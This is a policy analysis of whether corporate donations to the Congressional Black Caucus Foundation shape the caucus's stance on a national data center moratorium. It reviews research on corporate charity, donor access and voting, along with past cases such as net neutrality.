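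The midterm elections gave the caucus more power over the agenda. Democrats won both houses, with a landslide majority in the House. Pallone would normally chair Energy and Commerce, and McGovern would chair Rules. Both support a moratorium, and they could decide which bills get hearings and how they reach the floor. Jeffries is in line to become speaker, and his support would probably matter more than theirs because a speaker can keep a bill from coming to a vote.

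With a majority that large, though, a few caucus members can rarely block a bill on their own, so a vague position that lets members vote differently would have little influence.

Even after the elections, Trump could veto a moratorium, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Nothing suggests that a moratorium has close to that much support, while the Ratepayer Protection Act's 417 votes would be more than enough in the House. For the next two years, the caucus has a realistic chance of strengthening the rules on costs and disclosure, but a moratorium would serve mainly as a bargaining position or a statement of what Democrats might do after 2028.

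Some activists still want the new Congress to try for a federal moratorium. Free Press Action's *Tell the Incoming Congress*, a petition published after the midterms, calls for one and argues that voters in both Republican and Democratic states have turned against data centers. Democrats could at least hold hearings on a moratorium, which would put company executives and residents of places like Bessemer and Memphis on the public record.

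If Trump signs BAAJA, the new majority will also inherit it. Democrats would need his agreement, or a two-thirds vote in both houses, to restore the longer period for filing lawsuits or the courts' power to suspend an approval. They could still push for tougher charges on data centers through new legislation or spending bills.

Any bill that has not become law expires when the Congress ends. Sponsors will have to reintroduce the moratorium, Mfume's bill and the community impact study, and co-sponsors will have to sign on again. Sewell will then have to decide whether to sign on to the national moratorium again in a Congress where her party controls the floor.

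## Whether corporate gifts change what lawmakers do

People who worry about the gifts usually have a chain of events in mind. A technology company gives to the foundation, lawmakers on its board value the help, the company's lobbyists get a hearing, and the caucus settles on a weaker position on data centers. Four claims have to be true for this to happen:

1. The companies want something from the caucus.
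2. Gifts to the foundation and the institute matter to caucus members.
3. The gifts bring access that others lack.
4. The access changes members' positions.

If each of the four claims is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is only about 41 percent likely. But gifts could also influence lawmakers without any private meeting, for instance by affecting which research the foundation publishes, so doubts about access don't rule out influence.

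Researchers have tested versions of all four claims. The best evidence on access and votes is about campaign money, which lawmakers need to keep their jobs, so that evidence only partly applies to gifts to a charity.

### What companies want from charitable giving

Amazon has written that it expects its support for groups like the foundation to advance its policy goals, but few companies are so open. To find out how common this motive is, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues examined grants made from 1998 to 2014 by 324 charitable foundations linked to large US companies (*Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, 2020).

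For each company and House district, they counted how many of the company's main lobbying issues fell under the local representative's committees. They then tracked the company's gifts in the district as representatives joined and left committees. A company that gives in a district because its employees live there has no obvious reason to give more when the representative joins the banking committee.

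The gifts rose and fell with representatives' committee seats. The gifts also fell when a representative left Congress, then later recovered, which would make sense if companies care about seniority. For example, in 2010, while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over credit card fees, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named for Joe Baca, a California congressman on the Financial Services Committee.

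The researchers used campaign contributions to estimate how much corporate charity is political. When the number of relevant issues rose by 1 percent, contributions from the company's political action committee rose by about 0.637 percent and its charitable gifts by 0.040 percent. They assumed that all the campaign money was political, and that the political part of charity responded just as strongly to the number of issues. The political share is then 0.040 divided by 0.637, or 6.3 percent. For all US corporate charity in 2014, that would be about $1.13 billion.

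The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If a committee seat raises the value of campaign money twice as much as that of charity, the political share doubles to 12.6 percent.

The 6.3 percent is an average over all kinds of charities, most of which have no lawmaker on their boards, so it does not show that only about $100,000 of the $1.6 million was political. Bertrand and colleagues found that a nonprofit with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate foundation grant, even after they accounted for its state, size and field. A company's foundation was also more likely to give to such a nonprofit when the politician sat on committees the company lobbied.

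The caucus's nonprofits fit that description unusually well, because the foundation's board alone includes several lawmakers. It is therefore safe to assume the companies want something from caucus members. They may want general goodwill, since Meta gave the same amount to the foundation and the Hispanic caucus's nonprofit within five weeks.

### Why lawmakers might value gifts they can't spend

Caucus members can't use the foundation's money for their campaigns or themselves. They may still value it because voters give politicians credit for good works. Senator Patty Murray of Washington, for example, described on her official website how she helped establish a housing charity for farmworkers.

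Caucus members have a more direct reason to care about the foundation, because it trains people for their offices. *CBCF Fellows Program Celebrates 40 Years* (Fields, 2026) describes the fellowships as a route into long legislative careers. Sewell discussed the foundation's work developing leaders in an interview, *CBCF Chair Terri Sewell Says the Next Fight is Preparing Black Leaders* (Brown, 2026). She would presumably not want those programs to shrink.

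But a member can care a lot about the foundation without caring much about any one donor. Gratitude or fear of losing the money is more plausible at the smaller institute because it depends more on these gifts.

The research on committee seats measures only what companies do, so it can't show whether lawmakers care about these gifts. Companies act as if lawmakers do care, but they could be wrong and keep giving anyway, since the sums are tiny compared with their profits.

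### How gifts can affect the nonprofits themselves

A company may also hope to change what a nonprofit tells the government. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, studied this using the public comments that federal agencies must consider before they finalize a rule. They matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants from corporate foundations and found three patterns:

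- A grant in the previous year was associated with a 76 percent increase in the chance that the nonprofit would comment on the same rule as its donor.
- The nonprofit's comments were closer in content to the donor's than other groups' comments on the same rule were. They were closest in the year after a grant.
- When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the donor's comments.

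Companies may be buying the comments, or they may be looking for nonprofits that already agree with them and giving them the money to speak up. The timing makes the second explanation harder to believe, because a company would have to find the nonprofit just as their views on a particular issue converged, but the researchers don't rule it out. They also point out that a regulator could be misled even if nobody changed their mind, because the regulator may not know that the company paid one of its apparently independent supporters.

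Some gifts look more like payment for a change in position. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to a professional association of children's dentists, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear."

In another of the paper's examples, which is closer to the data center debate, utilities funded local NAACP chapters and then asked them to support rules that favored fossil fuels. The NAACP's national office published a paper denouncing the practice, and the organization has since fought utilities over data center rates in Wisconsin. The money evidently didn't secure the NAACP's lasting support, but it may have gained the utilities some useful help from local chapters.

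Such support can help a company more than another lobbyist would. Lorenz, whom Bertrand and colleagues cite, studied bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014 and found that they were more likely to receive committee consideration when groups with different interests supported them. Neither the size of the coalition nor its campaign contributions made a detectable difference. A bill backed by both Amazon and a respected Black organization would have support from groups with different interests.

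The foundation publishes policy research and chooses topics for its conference, so its donors could affect the debate without lobbying anyone. To look for this, a researcher could compare the foundation's work on data centers with that of similar organizations that take no technology money. A difference wouldn't prove donor influence, but a change in the foundation's work soon after a large gift would be more suspicious.

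### Whether gifts bring access

The best evidence that money brings access is an experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016). In the summer of 2013, the liberal advocacy group CREDO Action asked the offices of 191 House members for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The members all belonged to one party, and none had yet co-sponsored the bill.

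Everyone CREDO planned to send had given to political campaigns. Its emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described the visitors as donors, while its emails to the other 127 called them constituents. The emails were otherwise the same.

| Who agreed to meet | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
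| The member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but they met much more senior people. Because CREDO chose the offices at random, lawmakers' existing friendships with donors or agreement with their views can't explain the difference.

These percentages are based on small numbers. Eight of the 64 offices offered the supposed donors a meeting with the member or chief of staff, while three of the other 127 offered such a meeting. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but the result for members alone is less certain. Some offices may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

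Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no evidence of an advantage for donors in public records requests to city governments in five states. This only weakly contradicts the congressional experiment, because cities have a legal duty to answer records requests, while a member of Congress can choose whom to meet.

The congressional experiment applies only partly to gifts like Meta's. A lawmaker may meet a campaign donor in the hope of another contribution, but a payment to the foundation can't fund a campaign. However, CREDO didn't claim in its emails that the visitors had given to the lawmaker they wanted to meet, so the offices may have been responding to the prospect of future support. A company that gives generously to a caucus charity might also look like a promising campaign donor.

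Unlike a campaign contribution alone, charitable giving can also bring executives and lawmakers together on a board or at a reception, without approval from the lawmaker's scheduler.

Donors have disagreed about whether they give for access. After companies first had to disclose such gifts, Roll Call's *Hill Foundations Attract Cash* (2009) asked several why they supported the Black and Hispanic caucuses' charities. Ford called its gifts community relations, not lobbying. Dell also denied a lobbying motive and said it had other ways to reach officials.

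The tobacco company Altria, which gave the foundation $206,000 in August 2008, around the time of the annual conference, was more candid. Its spokesman described the two groups' conferences as "places where issues that are important to our business are discussed." Congress was then considering a tobacco bill that would have banned other flavored cigarettes but exempted menthol, which about three-quarters of Black smokers preferred. The caucus was divided over the bill.

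Dell's answer points to the main problem with the third claim, which is that large companies have lobbyists and can usually get meetings without giving to a charity. The caucus even seeks out meetings with companies. Horsford, its chairman at the time, wrote in the Congressional Black Caucus's *What Good Looks Like* (2024) that the caucus had met with more than 50 chief executives over several months to discuss diversity and racial equity.

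A resident of Bessemer who opposes a data center has much less access to lawmakers than Amazon does, but most of that gap would remain if Amazon stopped giving. The gifts probably add informal contact and familiarity to the access Amazon already has. They might matter more for a company that caucus members don't know.

### Whether contributions change votes

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, either contributions had no statistically significant effect or lawmakers who received more money from a group were less likely to support it.

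They also ran their own analysis of House members from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings of how often each member voted with business. An extra $60,000 from corporate political action committees was associated with a change of at most two points on the 100-point scale, compared with more than 30 points for replacing a Democrat with a Republican. When they compared each lawmaker only with the same lawmaker at other times, the effect of contributions disappeared.

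That last comparison is the most useful for understanding the caucus. All its members are Democrats, so party can't explain why Sewell supports a moratorium and others don't. If more money from a donor usually moved individual lawmakers toward the donor's position, a comparison over time should have shown it.

Studies of this kind can still miss an effect because, as Kalla and Broockman point out, donors may give most to lawmakers whose support is in doubt. Suppose one lawmaker receives nothing from a company and votes with it 50 percent of the time. Another would vote with it 30 percent of the time without a contribution, but receives one and does so 50 percent of the time. Their voting records look the same, so a simple comparison would show no effect from the money.

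Kalla and Broockman concluded that their access experiment could reveal little about legislation, because only nine lawmakers co-sponsored the chemical bill during the study. The share of lawmakers who co-sponsored it was the same whether or not their offices had heard about donors.

The effect may also vary by issue. Ansolabehere and colleagues mention two papers that tried to account for each lawmaker's fixed views. One found a significant effect in all six of its tests on banking votes, while the other found one in only five of 50 tests across a wider range of issues. Money could matter more on technical questions that few voters follow, but two papers are too few to establish that.

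Data centers are no longer an obscure issue. Two-thirds of Black respondents oppose having one nearby, so a caucus member who openly sided with the companies would take a political risk. Any effect of a charitable gift is therefore unlikely to appear in a vote on a national halt.

The details of a bill are a better place to look for influence. If a bill requires data centers to pay for "upgrades," that word might cover both new power plants and power lines, or only the lines. The narrower definition would leave households paying more. Few voters would notice it, and a lawmaker who heard mainly from companies could accept it in good faith.

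Most of the studies in the review looked only at recorded votes, so they would miss influence over wording, hearings or bills that never reach the floor. The caucus's deliberations on data centers are also private. If someone persuaded members to drop a demand before January, the public might never know they had considered it.

### Sewell and the moratorium

Sewell, who chairs the foundation, has co-sponsored the policy that would hurt the donors most, which is evidence against the theory that donors control the caucus.

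Sewell supported the moratorium even though she had the easier option of supporting only the Ratepayer Protection Act, as most of her colleagues did. Her support may not have hurt her donors, since the bill arguably had no chance of passing, and lawmakers do sometimes sign on to popular bills that they expect to fail.

Her choice shows that a lawmaker can lead the foundation and publicly oppose its donors on a major issue, but not how hard she will push for the moratorium inside the caucus. Better evidence would come from whether she argues for the moratorium as the common position or accepts a compromise the companies like.

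### The campaign over tech hiring

The caucus has also pressured technology companies for more than a decade. In May 2015 it launched a campaign, originally called TECH2020, to get them to hire more Black workers and put more Black people in leadership. The Congressional Black Caucus's *#CBCTECH2025* lists Black directors who joined technology companies' boards over the next five years, including at Amazon, Facebook and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

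The caucus can't take credit for all those appointments, since investors and employees wanted change too. The same page lists seven organizations that had adopted its plans for recruiting and keeping Black employees. Most were professional or advocacy groups, and Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft were not among them.

The caucus later took a harder line. In a December 2023 letter, it asked Fortune 500 companies to reaffirm their commitment to diversity, report on the promises they had made after George Floyd's murder and work with caucus members on legislation. In follow-up guidance the next month, it promised to keep individual answers confidential but warned that it would publicly name companies that refused to respond.

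This record counts against the idea that gifts stop the caucus from criticizing donors. But it is easier to challenge a donor over hiring than over data centers. A technology company can add a Black director with little disruption, while a halt on data centers could disrupt its whole business. A company might tolerate criticism over hiring and still expect help with getting data centers built.

The campaign also suggests that a company may pay for scholarships and fellowships for Black students because the caucus has criticized it over diversity. In that case the caucus would be influencing the company, at least at first, but it could cause trouble later if the company came to expect something in return.

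### The net neutrality dispute

Caucus members have sided with large donors before, most notably over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all online traffic equally. In October 2009, 72 House Democrats, including some caucus members, wrote to the Federal Communications Commission expressing concern about its planned net neutrality rules. AT&T, Verizon and other providers opposed strict rules. Color of Change, which now campaigns for the data center moratorium, supported net neutrality and criticized the caucus members who didn't.

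The providers had close ties to the foundation. Earlier that year, Roll Call reported that Verizon had given it $155,000 since the previous September and that the company's chief lobbyist sat on the foundation's board.

The money may not explain the members' position, because they also worried that strict rules would discourage companies from building broadband networks, including in Black neighborhoods with poor service. The main union for telephone workers had similar concerns about investment and jobs. A lawmaker could hold this view without ever speaking to a donor. Verizon would then have good reason to support groups tied to that lawmaker, so the gifts could result from the agreement rather than cause it.

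The caucus was also divided. John Conyers of Michigan, one of its founders, had co-sponsored a 2006 bill to write net neutrality into law.

Later events fit the rival explanation better. In April 2019, the House voted 232–190 to restore net neutrality rules, and every Democrat who voted was in favor. Verizon was still supporting the foundation in 2026, when the foundation's conference had a Verizon lounge. If the gifts helped to hold some members' support in 2009, they couldn't do so once the party and its voters cared enough about net neutrality.

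That would do little to satisfy people who wanted the rules in 2009. A company can gain a lot from a delay, and a data center that opens before Congress acts may run for decades.

It is similarly hard to tell whether corporate gifts have influenced the current debate. Carter signed a letter in favor of planned growth and sits on the foundation's board with an Amazon executive. But he also represents a state where Meta is spending $50 billion, so his position would be unsurprising even if no technology company had ever given to the foundation. A fair test would compare his statements before and after he joined the board, and compare him with members from similar districts who have no role in either nonprofit.

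### Earlier criticism and the groups' replies

Critics have raised these concerns for almost 20 years. In *For Rent or Sale*, an article for the left-wing site Black Agenda Report, Dixon (2007) asked whether the foundation and institute really belonged to Black lawmakers, their voters or corporate donors.

The best-known investigation appeared in the New York Times in February 2010. According to AFRO's *New York Times Questions Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's Fundraising*, the Times reported that only $1 million of the more than $55 million raised between 2004 and 2008 went to the caucus's political action committee. AFRO says the foundation raised all of it, but a charity can't fund a political action committee, so the total probably combines money raised by several caucus groups.

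The Times also reported that lobbyists and executives from energy companies, including Peabody Energy and Entergy, helped draft a report in the caucus's name that contained the companies' positions on controversial issues. If the account is right, this is more troubling than a list of gifts, because the companies helped write what the public would take to be the caucus's own view. The account doesn't establish whether members would have taken different positions without the companies' involvement. Entergy now supplies power for data centers and has a representative on the foundation's advisory council.

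Randal Maurice Jelks, a historian at the University of Kansas, called the investigation "fairly incriminating" in *What is Going on with the Congressional Black Caucus?*

The foundation called the article "tasteless." Its chief executive, Elsie Scott, defended taking money from alcohol and tobacco companies. "Black people gamble. Black people smoke. Black people drink," she told the Times, arguing that the foundation should take back some of the money they spend and use it for good causes. Barbara Lee of California, who then chaired the caucus, said the newspaper had recklessly treated legally separate organizations as one.

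Lee was right that the organizations are legally separate, and confusing them leads to mistakes like the one over the $55 million. But that doesn't resolve the concern about influence when the same lawmakers serve in the caucus and on the nonprofits' boards. Scott's reply explains why the foundation takes the money but doesn't address what donors might get in return.

The president of the Hispanic caucus's charity gave a more relevant answer in Roll Call's 2009 article, saying that board members worked only on the charity's mission when conducting board business. That could well be true, but it doesn't cover conversations before and after board meetings.

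The broadest recent criticism comes from Anthony Karefa Rogers-Wright, who argues in the Black Agenda Report article *The r(AI)cial Divide of Big Tech and Data Center Buildout* (2026) that technology companies have gotten lawmakers in both parties, social services and even mainstream environmental groups to serve their interests. He says this lets the companies treat Black and poor communities as "sacrifice zones."

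Rogers-Wright is right to look beyond a single donation, since a company can fund many organizations that seem independent of one another. The turbines in Memphis are also an example of companies burdening Black neighborhoods. But the claim that companies have completely captured lawmakers doesn't fit the companies' recent defeats. The House voted 417–3 for a bill on data center costs, and communities have blocked many projects. Some lawmakers may still do what companies want.

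### The case for taking the money

The foundation's programs need funders, and few Black students or young professionals would be better off if it returned the gifts. Starting a career in a congressional office often means little or no pay in an expensive city, which favors people whose families can support them. Fellowships reduce that advantage. Critics who want the foundation to refuse corporate money should explain who would fund its programs instead, though its 2024 surplus suggests it could manage without these four donors.

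Companies also know things that lawmakers need to know. An engineer who runs a data center can explain how much cooling water it uses or whether it can use less power when the grid is short. Listening to that engineer isn't corrupt, but members could hear the same information at a public hearing, where a utility watchdog or a resident could challenge it.

Members answer to voters who want jobs as well as voters who want clean air. More than a quarter of Black respondents in the September poll neither supported nor opposed a local data center, and leaders in Richland Parish see large benefits from theirs. A member who backs a data center with conditions may be accurately representing constituents, even if Meta also favors the result.

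These are good reasons to take corporate money and talk to companies, but weaker reasons to give donors board seats or an advisory role on policy. The foundation could withdraw those roles and still accept gifts, though it might raise less if access is part of what donors want.

### Conflicts of interest without a changed vote

A lawmaker has a conflict of interest when another interest could reasonably be expected to interfere with their public duty, even if they do nothing wrong. Caucus members who help run a nonprofit have this conflict however they vote, because they want the nonprofit to do well and also have to decide how strictly to regulate some of its donors.

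Federal judges have to step aside when people could reasonably question their impartiality. House members don't have to, for good reason. Another judge can take over a case, but a district has only one representative, so its residents would have no vote in the House if that person stepped aside.

In Buckley v. Valeo in 1976, the Supreme Court upheld limits on campaign contributions partly to prevent "corruption or the appearance of corruption." The case was about campaigns and doesn't make gifts to caucus charities improper, but its reasoning applies to them fairly well. If Black voters think that donors shaped the caucus's position on data centers, they may distrust that position even if members reached it honestly.

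Bertrand and colleagues also object that corporate gifts made for political purposes are unfair to other taxpayers, who help pay for them. A company can generally deduct a gift to a charity like the foundation from its taxable income, but it can't deduct its lobbying expenses.

Some objections to corporate gifts are not about influence. In October 2026, Black activists and media figures urged the foundation to reject money from the data analysis company Palantir, citing surveillance and civil rights (McMorris, *Black Leaders Urge CBC Foundation to Reject Palantir Funding*, 2026). People who think a company harms Black communities may not want a Black institution to take its money or improve its reputation, even if the gifts don't influence any lawmaker.

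The foundation could reduce the appearance of a conflict without refusing all corporate gifts. It could publish the amount and purpose of each gift and list any board seats, speaking slots or receptions that came with it. It could also pair any executive who speaks about data centers with someone who has studied their drawbacks, as the institute did when it put a civil rights lawyer on its 2025 panel about turning waste into energy.
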